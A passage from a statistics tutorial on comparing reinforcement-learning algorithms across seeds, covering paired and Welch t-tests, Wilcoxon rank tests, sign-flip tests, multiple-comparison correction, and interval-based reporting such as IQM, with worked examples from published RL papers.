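Both brackets are positive if *X* is larger and negative if *Y* is, so their product is never negative. The average of that product is 2Cov(*f*(*X*), *g*(*X*)), so the covariance cannot be negative either.

The argument fails if the two policies respond to the input in opposite directions. *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* reports experiments on an ordinary inventory model in which the method produced a negative correlation and so increased the variance. *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* notes that the method works well across a broad range of models but can be proved to help for only a limited class of them. Its proofs rely on monotonicity, the property used above, and on continuity, meaning that small changes in the input produce small changes in the result.

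Training a neural network doesn't obviously have either property. A larger random number does not give better initial weights, and a tiny change early in training can change the rest of the run. The proofs therefore don't carry over to reinforcement learning, and researchers have to measure the correlation.

### What pairing costs

The paired test has *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, compared with 2*n* − 2 for Student's test on the same runs and up to 2*n* − 2 for Welch's. Its threshold for *t* is therefore higher, and pairing has to reduce the standard error enough to compensate.

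With equal variances, the half-width of the paired interval is the t threshold for *n* − 1 degrees of freedom times √[2σ²(1 − ρ)/*n*]. For independent runs it is the threshold for 2*n* − 2 degrees of freedom times √(2σ²/*n*). The paired interval is narrower when

ρ > 1 − (t₂ₙ₋₂ / tₙ₋₁)².

| Seeds per algorithm | Paired threshold for t | Independent threshold for t | Paired interval if the correlation is zero | Break-even correlation |
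|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 | 55% wider | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 | 20% wider | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 8% wider | 0.14 |
| 20 | 2.09 | 2.02 | 3% wider | 0.06 |

Sharma writes that with zero correlation, paired evaluation reduces to independent evaluation "without loss of efficiency". This is true of the variance of the estimated difference but not of the interval or the test, because the researcher estimates that variance from *n* differences instead of 2*n* scores. Sharma's formula for the ratio of the two standard errors ignores the degrees of freedom, and so does the conclusion that any positive correlation narrows the interval. The omission made no practical difference with 22 seeds, where pairing narrows the interval if the correlation exceeds about 0.06 and most of the measured correlations were above 0.9. It matters with three or five seeds, where Sharma expects the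 largest gains.

Pairing reduces power when scores are uncorrelated. In the simulations of Colas and colleagues with a relative effect size of 2, Student's test had about 47 per cent power with three runs per algorithm and 79 per cent with five. A paired test on uncorrelated scores would have only about 29 and 66 per cent. For the same effect size, de Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, found that the paired test on three pairs passed 80 per cent power only when the correlation exceeded about 0.8.

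The break-even point is a little lower for power than for interval width. At a correlation of 0.5, the differences have the same standard deviation as the scores, so de Winter's results for the one-sample test apply. With three pairs and a relative effect size of 2, that test had 47 per cent power, almost the same as Student's test. A correlation of about 0.3 is enough for the paired test to match Welch's test, which had 37 per cent power.

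Medical researchers face the same trade-off when they test a health programme on whole towns. Martin, Diehr and colleagues (1993) point out in *The effect of matching on the power of randomized community intervention studies* that such trials are expensive and include very few towns, so investigators often match towns with similar populations to gain power. They add that matching improves power only in certain circumstances. Reinforcement-learning researchers who work with large models are in much the same position.

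### A worked example: Cue-GRPO

GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that trains a language model by sampling a group of answers to each question and rewarding those that score above the group's average. Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) proposed a variant, Cue-GRPO, in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*. It gives more credit to correct answers that use a solution method rare in the group. They trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model with each method on seeds 7, 42 and 123.

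They tested the trained models on 90 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, sampling 256 answers to each. The table gives pass@256, the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer among the 256.

| Seed | Cue-GRPO | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 3.4 |
| 42 | 52.2 | 47.8 | 4.4 |
| 123 | 46.7 | 44.4 | 2.3 |

The differences have a mean of 3.37 points and a standard deviation of 1.05. The standard error is 1.05/√3 = 0.61, so t is 5.55 with two degrees of freedom, and the paired t-test gives p = 0.03.

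The standard deviations are 3.18 for Cue-GRPO and 2.35 for GRPO. Welch's test therefore has a standard error of √[(3.18² + 2.35²)/3] = 2.28, which gives t = 1.48 with 3.7 degrees of freedom and p = 0.22. The two p-values differ so much because the methods' scores have a correlation of 0.97 over the three seeds, with both methods doing best on seed 42.

The paired test gives only weak evidence of a real improvement. Cue-GRPO's three leads amount to three, four and two extra problems solved out of 90. Redoing the paired test on these counts gives p = 0.035. Had GRPO solved one more problem on seed 123, p would have been 0.09. Had Cue-GRPO solved one more on seed 42, p would have been 0.06, because the larger lead would also have made the differences more variable. Cao and colleagues sampled the test answers without fixing a seed, so evaluating the same models again could easily change a count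 by one.

The result also depends on the metric. Cao and colleagues report the same runs at eight budgets, from one answer per problem to 256. At pass@1, Cue-GRPO's lead is −0.1, +1.0 and −0.5 points on the three seeds, and the paired test gives p = 0.79. The test gives p = 0.11 both at pass@128 and for the area under the whole curve, which is the paper's own summary measure. Only pass@256 gives a p-value below 0.05. Cao and colleagues had reason to expect the largest gains at high budgets, because their method is meant to preserve unusual solutions that turn up only in many attempts. That justifies looking at pass@256, but the result would be more convincing if they had named it the main metric before training.

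Three pairs are also too few to establish the correlation that makes pairing worthwhile. The same runs and seeds that gave a correlation of 0.97 between the methods give one of almost exactly −1 at pass@1, where the paired standard error is 0.45 points and the independent one is 0.35.

The seed 42 pair may also be biased in Cue-GRPO's favour, because Cao and colleagues used that seed to compare different settings of their method, and those comparisons may have influenced the final settings. They ran the main experiment on seed 42 and trained on the other two seeds to check robustness. Cue-GRPO's lead was largest on seed 42 at all eight budgets. Without that pair, two pairs remain and p is about 0.12.

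Those extra experiments included a second GRPO run from seed 42 with the same settings. It reached a pass@128 of 37.8, compared with 41.7 for the original run. Cao and colleagues advise against comparing the two sets of results directly, and part of the gap comes from sampling new test answers. Still, the 3.9-point gap is larger than Cue-GRPO's lead at pass@128 on any of the three seeds. If one method can get different results from the same seed, giving two methods the same seed does little to ensure that they face the same randomness.

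Cao and colleagues did not run either t-test across seeds. Their significance test compares the two seed 42 models on each problem. Cue-GRPO gave more correct answers on 29 problems, GRPO gave more on 15, and they tied on the rest (p = 0.049). This test is also paired, but it pairs results by problem rather than by seed, so it applies only to those two trained models.

### Building a paired design

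Giving two programs the same seed number does not ensure that they receive the same randomness. Patterson and colleagues explain why with the example of a researcher testing whether an extra output head, which predicts the next state, improves a network's internal representation. The researcher trains 30 agents with the head and 30 without it on Puddle World, a small navigation task, and sets one global seed at the start of each run.

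The network with the extra head has more weights to initialise, so it draws more numbers from the random number generator. The two generators are then in different states when the program picks a starting position, and the two agents with seed 0 start in different places. In Puddle World the starting position strongly affects an agent's rewards, so the two agents learn from very different data. The average over many agents is still correct, but the runs in each pair have almost nothing in common, so a paired test gains no power.

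Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random-number generators for the agent and the environment. The extra head then changes only the agent's sequence of random numbers, and both agents with seed 0 start in the same place. The inventory simulations support this, since giving each random input its own stream and sharing every stream between policies usually reduced the variance most.

Two agents run with the same seed share the starting positions and the environment's random disturbances, but they will reach different states if they act differently. Patterson and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they write that the two agents would see exactly the same sequence of observations. The agents may stop sharing even the starting positions and disturbances later in the run. If one generator supplies both, an agent that finishes its first episode sooner draws fewer random numbers,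 so its second episode starts from a different position. Using a fresh generator for each episode, seeded from the run's seed and the episode number, prevents this.

It is worth checking that the pairing works before running the full experiment. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes paired experiments that used matched generators and recorded digests of the transitions and trajectories. A digest is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data change. Comparing digests of the starting positions for two paired runs would show whether their generators were out of step.

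Two algorithms that use the same network can also start from the same saved weights for each seed. If one has an extra head, the researcher can copy the layers they have in common. When algorithms fine-tune a pretrained model, as GRPO and Cue-GRPO do, every run usually starts from one checkpoint. This comparison is fair, but it doesn't create pairs, because a checkpoint shared by all runs doesn't make results differ between seeds. It also limits the conclusion to that checkpoint. To pair by checkpoint, a researcher needs to train both algorithms from each of several checkpoints.

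Evaluation is the easiest part to pair. Both trained agents can play the same 100 episodes, with the same starting positions and disturbances. *OSCC* (2026), a study of games with incomplete information, compared estimates from paired and independent random draws. On each of five training seeds, pairing cut the variance to about 44 per cent of its value with independent draws. Pairing the episodes reduces evaluation noise but not the variation between training runs.

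Each seed should supply only one difference to the test, whatever the matched runs share. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, for example, averages over the checkpoints for each seed and training phase before comparing phases across seeds. Treating each checkpoint's difference as a separate pair would be the same mistake as counting evaluation episodes as runs.

### Deciding before the results, and handling missing runs

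The researcher should decide whether to pair runs before seeing any scores. GraphPad's manual also advises making pairing part of the experimental design rather than adding it after collecting the data.

The six invented scores from the start of the report, 100, 110 and 120 for algorithm A and 130, 140 and 150 for algorithm B, show that the result of a paired t-test can depend on how the same scores are matched. If a researcher sorts both lists and matches them in order, every difference is 30, so the standard deviation of the differences is zero and t is infinite. Matching 100 with 150, 110 with 140 and 120 with 130 gives differences of 50, 30 and 10, so t is 2.6 and p = 0.12. Either p-value is meaningful only if the matching follows a rule fixed in advance, such as matching by seed number.

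Choosing between the paired test and Welch's after seeing which gives the smaller p-value raises the false positive rate, for the same reason that choosing between Student's and Welch's this way does. Testing the correlation between the paired values first, using the p-value that Prism reports for example, does not help much. With three pairs the correlation must exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and with five it must exceed 0.88, so a correlation large enough to make pairing worthwhile would usually not be significant. A better approach is to estimate the correlation from earlier runs of similar algorithms on the same task, then commit to one test for the new seeds. Without such evidence, Welch's test is safer for three to five seeds. From about ten seeds, pairing loses so little power that even a modest correlation makes up for it.

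Researchers also need a rule for crashed runs, because a missing score leaves its partner without a pair. If the cause has nothing to do with the algorithm, such as a power cut, the researcher can run the same seed again. If a rerun is impossible, the researcher has to drop both runs from the paired test and should report how many pairs were lost. Methods exist for samples in which only some values have partners, but a rerun is simpler.

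A run that crashes because of the algorithm itself counts as a result and should stay in the comparison. Suppose a new algorithm scores 100 on eight seeds and diverges on the other two, where its agent earns nothing. Its mean score is 80, but dropping the two failed pairs would raise it to 100. The researcher should instead score such runs by a rule set in advance, for instance by using the return of the last working network or of an agent that acts at random. Patterson and colleagues note that scientists who study rats in mazes commonly exclude animals that perform poorly, because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Reinforcement-learning researchers have no comparable knowledge that would justify removing a run.

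Replacing a failed seed for only one algorithm is worse still, because it gives that algorithm alone a second chance. If a seed must be replaced for a reason unrelated to either algorithm, both should use the next seed on a list written before the experiment.

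## Ranking the runs with Wilcoxon's two tests

The t-tests, paired or not, compare means, and one collapsed run can move a mean a long way. In 1945 Frank Wilcoxon introduced two tests that use ranks instead, the rank-sum test for independent runs and the signed-rank test for matched ones. The rank-sum test is also called the Mann–Whitney test because Henry Mann and Donald Whitney published an equivalent form in 1947. According to *How Frank Wilcoxon helped statisticians walk the non parametric path* in *Significance*, Wilcoxon gave only a few points of the statistic's distribution, while Mann and Whitney showed that the distribution approaches a normal one even with quite small samples.

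One set of scores can illustrate both tests. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models to search for passages and answer questions from them. They trained every method with the same eight seeds, and runs that shared a seed started from the same weights and saw the training data in the same order. The table shows scores for two of their baselines, CM-RL and AM-CF, on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several linked facts. Each score is the percentage of questions for which the model gave both the right answer and the complete supporting evidence.

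| Seed | CM-RL | AM-CF | Difference | Rank of the difference by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 29.75 | 31.44 | +1.69 | 4 |
| 23 | 31.57 | 32.35 | +0.78 | 1 |
| 37 | 32.52 | 36.53 | +4.01 | 7 |
| 41 | 30.49 | 31.53 | +1.04 | 2 |
| 53 | 33.93 | 32.40 | −1.53 | 3 |
| 67 | 30.24 | 32.69 | +2.45 | 6 |
| 79 | 31.77 | 33.88 | +2.11 | 5 |
| 97 | 27.93 | 32.89 | +4.96 | 8 |

### The rank-sum test

The rank-sum test does not use the seed numbers and treats the 16 runs as independent. The researcher ranks all the scores together, from 1 for the lowest to 16 for the highest, and adds up one algorithm's ranks. AM-CF's runs have ranks 5, 6, 9, 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16, which sum to 85.

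The null hypothesis is that both algorithms' scores come from the same distribution. If so, every set of 8 of the 16 ranks was equally likely to go to AM-CF. Of the 12,870 possible sets, 534 have a sum of 85 or more. Another 534 are equally extreme in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is 1,068/12,870, or 0.083. Welch's test on the same 16 scores gives 0.04.

Mann and Whitney's version counts wins and gives the same p-value. Comparing each AM-CF run with each CM-RL run takes 64 comparisons, of which AM-CF wins 49. This count, called U, always equals the rank sum minus a constant, here 36.

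The calculation assumes that the runs are independent but not that their scores are normally distributed. If AM-CF's lowest run had scored 0 or −1,000, its rank would have dropped from 5 to 1 in either case. Taking the logarithm of every score also leaves the p-value unchanged, because the order stays the same.

Ranking does not make up for a lack of independence. Li and Shi used the Mann–Whitney test to compare methods with 12 scores each, but those scores came from three random seeds with four episodes each. There may therefore be little more than three independent values per method, too few for a p-value below 0.10. Li and Shi also report that in some games an agent that always took its most probable action played all 12 episodes identically. A rank test comparing 12 copies of one score with 12 copies of another would give a p-value below one in a million, although the data contain only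 two distinct numbers.

### What a significant rank-sum result means

U divided by the number of comparisons estimates the probability that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other. For AM-CF against CM-RL, the estimate is 49/64, or 0.77. Some researchers report this probability with a bootstrap interval instead of a p-value.

Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that textbooks state the null hypothesis too broadly when they say that the two distributions are identical. As the samples grow, the test becomes certain to detect a difference only if the probability of winning is not one half, as David van Dantzig proved in 1951. Grendár illustrates this with pairs of 1,000-value samples from two normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimated probability of winning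 averaged 0.50, the value expected under the null hypothesis, even though the distributions differ.

The choice of null hypothesis also affects the p-value. In Grendár's simulation, the estimated probability had a standard deviation of 0.0155, but the usual formula, which assumes identical distributions, gives 0.0129. A test using this formula would therefore report a difference about 10 per cent of the time instead of 5, even though neither distribution tends to produce higher values.

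Schlag (2015), in *Who gives Direction to Statistical Testing?*, argues that both Wilcoxon tests can show that two methods differ, but cannot show which is better without further assumptions. All 32 economics papers he surveyed had used the tests to claim that one method was better without making such assumptions. Colas and colleagues raised much the same objection to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The objection is less serious for the rank-sum test, which mostly detects when one algorithm wins more often, although unequal spreads can still cause some false alarms. Fay and Proschan, in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, explain that a result can be read as showing either a difference or a direction because the same decision rule and p-value can go with many different sets of assumptions. A paper should therefore state its assumptions as well as the name of the test.

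Colas and colleagues describe the rank-sum test as a comparison of medians that assumes distributions of the same shape and spread. Under that assumption, the description is correct. If algorithm B's distribution is A's shifted up by five points, the median, the mean and every percentile rise by five points, so testing for a shift in one tests for a shift in all of them. Without the assumption, the test is not a test of medians, as *Mann-Whitney test is not just a test of medians* (Hart, 2001) explained to medical researchers. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* adds that a difference in spread can give a small p-value even when the two groups have equal means and equal medians.

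A small example shows how far the probability of winning can depart from the median. Suppose each run of three algorithms ends in one of three scores with equal chance:

- A scores 2, 4 or 9.
- B scores 1, 6 or 8.
- C scores 3, 5 or 7.

Algorithms A, B and C all have a mean of 5. A beats B in five of the nine pairings, although A's median is 4 and B's is 6. B also beats C in five of nine, and C beats A in five of nine. With several hundred runs of each, the rank-sum test would probably find all three differences significant, and a researcher who read each result as "better" would rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Ranking by mean or median cannot produce such a circle, because an algorithm's mean and median don't depend on which algorithm it is compared with.

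Reinforcement-learning algorithms often have return distributions with different shapes. When Colas and colleagues simulated distributions with equal medians, the Mann–Whitney test rejected the null hypothesis far too often if one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, the test limits the influence of the crashed seeds, but its p-values are evidence about how often a run of one method beats a run of SAC, not about the interquartile means reported beside them.

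### The signed-rank test

The signed-rank test ranks the differences within pairs by size, ignoring their signs. The last column of the table gives these ranks for the eight differences between AM-CF and CM-RL. Only the difference on seed 53 is negative, and it has rank 3, so the negative ranks sum to 3 and the positive ranks to 33.

Under the null hypothesis, the differences are symmetric about zero, so each rank is equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight ranks have 2⁸ = 256 possible sign patterns. In five of them, the negative ranks sum to 3 or less: no negative ranks, rank 1 alone, rank 2 alone, rank 3 alone, or ranks 1 and 2 together. Five more are equally extreme in the other direction, so p is 10/256, or 0.039. The paired t-test gives 0.029.

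The researcher usually drops differences of exactly zero and gives tied differences the average of their ranks. Ties are common when the score is a success rate over few episodes. Unlike in the rank-sum test, taking logarithms of the scores can change the result of the signed-rank test, because it can change which differences are largest.

The signed-rank and paired t-tests can favour different algorithms. Suppose a new algorithm beats an old one by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points on seven seeds and loses by 40 points on the eighth, where training collapsed. The mean difference is −1.5 points and the standard deviation is 15.7, so t is about −0.27 and p is 0.79. The t-test result slightly favours the old algorithm but is far from significant.

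In the signed-rank test, the collapse has rank 8 and the seven gains have ranks 1 to 7, which sum to 28. The negative ranks sum to 8 or less in 25 of the 256 sign patterns, so the two-sided p is 50/256, or 0.195. This is not significant either, but the ranks favour the new algorithm. The result would be the same whether the collapse was a loss of 8 points or 4,000. With a loss of 8 points, the mean difference would be +2.5 and the t-test would also favour the new algorithm (t = 1.51, p = 0.18).

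Whether to compare means or ranks depends on how the algorithm will be used. A researcher who can train only once and must use the result should care about the mean, which is lower for the new algorithm on these eight seeds. A researcher who trains several times and keeps the best run loses little from an occasional collapse, so the seven small gains matter more. Ranks are a good choice if the collapse was a fluke unrelated to the algorithm, but a poor one if the algorithm is prone to collapse.

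The signed-rank test assumes that the differences are symmetric about their centre. If they are, the centre is both their mean and their median, and the test applies to either. The eight invented differences look far from symmetric. Even for asymmetric differences, the sum of the positive ranks equals the number of pairs of seeds, counting each seed with itself as a pair, whose average difference is positive. In the example, 28 of the 36 pairs have a positive average, and the 8 with a negative average are those that include the collapsed seed. The test is therefore roughly a test of whether the average difference over two randomly chosen seeds is more likely to be positive than negative. This lies between testing the mean, as the paired t-test does, and testing the median.

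### The sign-flip test

Several papers from 2026 use the exact sign-flip test with seven or eight matched seeds. It works like the signed-rank test but uses the differences themselves instead of their ranks. The p-value is the share of sign patterns whose mean difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

For AM-CF and CM-RL, the observed differences sum to 15.51. Only four sign patterns give a sum at least that high: all signs positive, or a minus sign on just one of the three smallest differences. Doubling this count to include the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 8/256, or 0.031.

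The older sign test counts only how many differences are positive and ignores their size. The table compares the p-values of all these tests on the MuSiQue scores and on the invented differences. In both sets, seven of the eight differences are positive.

| Test | What it uses | AM-CF against CM-RL | +1 to +7 and −40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Sizes, assuming normal differences | 0.029 | 0.79 |
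| Sign-flip test | Sizes | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| Signed-rank test | Ranks of sizes | 0.039 | 0.195 |
| Sign test | Signs only | 0.070 | 0.070 |

The sign-flip test gives a p-value of 1 for the invented differences. The gains add up to only 28, so no choice of signs brings the total closer to zero than 12, the size of the observed total. A test that compares means is therefore still vulnerable to a collapsed run, even if it doesn't assume normality.

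According to *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the sign-flip test assumes either that the two scores in a pair are exchangeable, or that the differences are independent and symmetric about zero. Equal means are not enough. In some medical trials, researchers toss a coin to decide which member of each pair gets the treatment, and this randomization justifies flipping the signs. In reinforcement learning, both algorithms run on every seed, so the justification has to come from the null hypothesis. If the two algorithms behave identically, swapping their labels doesn't change the distribution of the scores, so the differences are symmetric about zero even if the scores are skewed.

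The paired differences can be far from symmetric if one algorithm sometimes collapses. Suppose B beats A by about one point on 90 per cent of seeds and loses by nine points on the rest, so their mean scores are equal. No collapse occurs in 48 per cent of experiments with seven seeds. All seven differences are then positive, the signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.016, and the researcher wrongly concludes that B has the higher mean. The paired t-test leads to the same mistake. No test can account for collapses that are absent from the data, unless the researcher has evidence of them from other experiments.

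### The smallest possible p-values

Like the counting test on the six invented scores, the Wilcoxon and sign-flip tests have a smallest possible p-value. With n matched seeds, the two-sided minimum for the signed-rank and sign-flip tests is 2/2ⁿ, which occurs when every seed favours the same algorithm. The rank-sum test has the same minimum as the counting test and reaches it when every run of one algorithm beats every run of the other. The t-tests have no such minimum because they assume normal distributions.

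| Runs per algorithm | Signed-rank or sign-flip test | Rank-sum test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.0006 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

A two-sided signed-rank test on five seeds cannot give a significant result at the 0.05 level, even if the new algorithm wins by a wide margin on every seed. *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026), a paper on image recognition, correctly uses the test only for its comparisons over ten paired seeds, and reports means and spreads without claiming significance for those with five or two. Its system won on every seed in most of the ten-seed comparisons, so those p-values are all 0.002. The paper notes that the test cannot then distinguish a clear lead from a much larger one.

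The rank-sum test needs fewer runs than the signed-rank test to reach 0.05. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* reports that the rank-sum test's p-value always exceeds 0.05 when the two groups have seven or fewer observations in total. Four runs of each algorithm are enough. So are two runs of one and eight of the other, where the smallest possible p-value is 2/45, or 0.044. Extra baseline runs can therefore partly make up for having only a few runs of a new algorithm that takes a lot of compute. They don't help a paired test unless the new algorithm runs on the same seeds.

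Software can hide these limits by using a normal approximation instead of the exact calculation. Without a continuity correction, the approximation gives p = 0.043 for the signed-rank test when all five differences are positive, instead of the exact 0.0625. For the rank-sum test on three runs against three with no overlap, it gives 0.0495 instead of the exact 0.10. Many programs offer both methods, and some switch to the approximation when there are ties, so a researcher with few runs should choose the exact method.

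A t-test on the ranks has a similar problem. In simulations by Colas and colleagues with three runs per algorithm and a relative effect size of 2, it had 63 per cent power, while the rank-sum test had none. But the t-test on ranks gives p = 0.02 whenever two groups of three runs do not overlap, which happens 10 per cent of the time when the algorithms are identical, so its higher power is not a real advantage.

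A paper that makes several comparisons needs even smaller p-values. Meng and colleagues made six main comparisons with the sign-flip test and adjusted them with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The method never lets an adjusted p-value fall below the one before it. In four comparisons, their algorithm won on all eight seeds, so each of the four had the smallest possible p-value, 0.0078, and an adjusted value of 0.047. A seventh comparison would have raised these adjusted values to 0.055, and none of the differences would have been significant at the 0.05 level.

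*How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* states that it does not adjust its p-values. With seven seeds, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0156, which Holm's method would raise to 0.0625 for four comparisons. On one benchmark the paper compares its method with 14 others, so no result there could remain significant after Holm's correction. The p-values are also a poor guide to the size of the differences. On that benchmark, p is 0.016 against both simple fine-tuning and a competing method called MOSAIC, but the interval for the lead in average performance is 0.56 to 0.60 against fine-tuning and 0.08 to 0.17 against MOSAIC.

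A test with enough seeds to reach significance may still fail to do so. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a method with four baselines on five seeds, where the lowest possible p-value for the rank-sum test was 0.008, and found no significant difference in a noisy environment. The test had an estimated power of only 33 per cent to detect baseline scores 1.5 times those of the method. With 15 seeds, every comparison gave p < 0.002.

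### Pairing by task instead of by seed

Researchers also use the signed-rank test to compare two algorithms over a collection of tasks. Janez Demšar recommended it for this purpose in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006), a paper on machine-learning classifiers. Each task supplies one pair, usually the two algorithms' average scores on that task over all seeds, and the test uses the difference within each pair. A significant result supports the claim that one algorithm tends to do better than the other on tasks like these. Adding seeds makes each task's difference more precise but does not add pairs.

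Li and Shi's scores show how such a claim can differ from results on single tasks. They compared two ways for a slow reasoning model to guide a fast game-playing model, one through text and one through a learned numerical signal. They tested seven Atari games separately and found the learned signal significantly better on two, with no significant difference on the other five. The changes in average score with the learned signal were +57, +28, −11, −12, −13, −21 and −33 per cent. The positive ranks sum to 12 and the negative ranks to 16, so the signed-rank test over games gives p = 0.81. The learned signal may well be better on those two games, but the scores give no evidence that it would be better on a new one.

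Percentages are necessary because raw scores differ so much between games. The lead on Ms. Pac-Man was 227 points, while the deficit on Enduro was about one point, so ranking the raw differences would give games with large scores the highest ranks. Demšar considered the signed-rank test more suitable than the paired t-test partly because it only requires that the differences can be ranked by size, but its result can still depend on how the researcher scales the scores.

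*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applied Wilcoxon's signed-rank test to 26 pairs of benchmark results in job-shop scheduling, the problem of assigning jobs to machines. It compared CDQAC, which learned only from randomly generated schedules, with an earlier method called DANIEL, and found p ≈ 0.018. Because the DANIEL results came from a single seed, the researchers retrained DANIEL on four seeds and got p ≈ 0.03. Both tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would double the p-values to about 0.04 and 0.06, so the second result would no longer be significant at the 0.05 level. If one trained network supplies the results on many benchmarks, the 26 differences are also not independent, because a lucky training run would improve many of them at once.

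Mixing tasks and seeds in one test makes it unclear what the claim is about. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) tested agents on 12 Atari games with ten seeds each and applied a one-sided sign test to all 120 pairs of scores. Suppose agent X beats agent Y on every seed of seven games and loses on every seed of the other five. X then wins 70 of the 120 pairs, which gives p ≈ 0.04. A sign test with one result per game would count seven wins out of 12 and give p = 0.39. The first p-value can support the claim that X is better on those 12 games, but not that it is better at Atari games in general, because the ten seeds of one game provide evidence about only that game.

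## Reporting intervals and robust averages instead of a test

Researchers often reduce a p-value to "significant" or "not significant". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend avoiding significance tests altogether and instead reporting the size of a difference with an interval around it. They also recommend summarising scores with averages that a few extreme results cannot dominate.

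### An interval in place of a verdict

Agarwal and colleagues object to the "dichotomous nature" of tests and to two common misreadings of them. Some researchers take a non-significant result as evidence that two algorithms perform equally well, and some treat a significant difference as an important one, although even a trivial difference becomes significant with enough runs.

Colas and colleagues' 2018 comparison of two DDPG variants shows what an interval adds to a p-value. With five seeds each, the parameter-noise variant led by 1,382 points, and Welch's test gave p = 0.10. The 95 per cent interval for the lead, calculated from the same means and standard deviations, is −361 to 3,125 points. At the upper end, the lead would be almost 90 per cent of the other variant's mean score, so a researcher who stopped at "not significant" might abandon a much better algorithm. With ten seeds the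 interval is 420 to 2,846 points, so the lead is significant but its size is still very uncertain.

Patterson and colleagues also prefer intervals, and advise putting one interval around the difference between two algorithms instead of one around each algorithm's mean. They add that researchers often misread the p-value as the test's error rate. A p-value is calculated assuming there is no difference, so it cannot be the probability that there is none. They cite statistical simulations and write that the true error rate at p = 0.05 may be as high as 26 per cent.

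A short calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose that half of all new algorithms perform exactly like their baselines, and that tests have 80 per cent power to detect the difference in the other half. A p-value very close to 0.05 is then only about 2.4 times as likely when a difference exists as when it does not, so about 29 per cent of such results are false positives. If only one new algorithm in ten differs from its baseline, the figure is 79 per cent. Results with much smaller p-values are more reliable, so when half of new algorithms differ from their baselines, only about 6 per cent of all results with p below 0.05 are false positives.

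A 95 per cent interval that ends exactly at zero corresponds to p = 0.05 and is equally weak evidence of a difference, so reporting an interval instead of a test does not remove this problem.

### Four summaries for many tasks

Agarwal and colleagues are mainly concerned with benchmarks that contain many tasks. Raw scores differ widely between tasks, so researchers first rescale them. On Atari games, 0 usually stands for an agent that acts at random and 1 for an average human player. Suppose an algorithm has these rescaled scores from four runs on each of three games:

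| Game | Scores of the four runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 1.3, 1.5, 3.0, 6.2 | 3.0 |

The mean over the games is 1.23, which is above human level only because of game C. The median of the three game means is 0.6, and would stay at 0.6 even if every score on game A fell to zero.

The interquartile mean (IQM) is a compromise between the mean and the median. The researcher sorts all 12 scores together, discards the lowest three and the highest three, and averages the other six. Here those six are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3, so the IQM is 0.65.

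A stratified bootstrap interval shows how much the IQM might change with new runs. The computer draws four scores with replacement from game A's four, does the same for games B and C, and calculates the IQM of the 12 drawn scores. It repeats this many times, and the interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the results. Agarwal and colleagues used 50,000 repetitions. Drawing separately for each game keeps every game's share of the scores fixed.

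A performance profile is a curve that shows the fraction of runs scoring above each possible threshold. In the example, half the runs score above 0.5 and a third score above 1. One extreme run can move the curve by at most 1/12 at any point. Two algorithms' curves often cross, which a single average would hide. On the full-length Atari benchmark, for example, the algorithm IQN had more runs than Rainbow above thresholds of 2 or higher, but fewer above lower thresholds.

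The probability of improvement is the chance that a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other on a randomly chosen task. The researcher calculates the share of wins on each task from the rank-sum statistic and averages the shares over the tasks. Agarwal and colleagues used this measure to check published claims on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games that tests how well agents generalise. One paper had claimed that its algorithm, UCB-DrAC, improved on another, PLR, but Agarwal's team estimated the probability of improvement at only 40 to 50 per cent. For several other claimed improvements it was 50 to 70 per cent. The measure ignores the size of a win, so an algorithm that is 1 per cent better on every run scores the same as one that is twice as good.

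These tools are now common. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches all three measures, and *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) uses the IQM and performance profiles to compare algorithms on 26 Atari games with five seeds each.

### The Atari 100k study

Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 games on which an agent may take only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game and compared median scores without intervals. Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms, one of them in two versions, 100 times on each game. They scored each of the 15,600 runs by its mean return over 100 episodes after training. They then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see how much a typical paper's results would vary.

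The medians varied so much that reliable comparisons needed about 50 to 100 runs per game. With the median, researchers would need about 25 runs per game to detect an algorithm 25 per cent better than SPR, one of the five, and 100 to detect one 10 per cent better. Comparisons using the IQM needed fewer runs.

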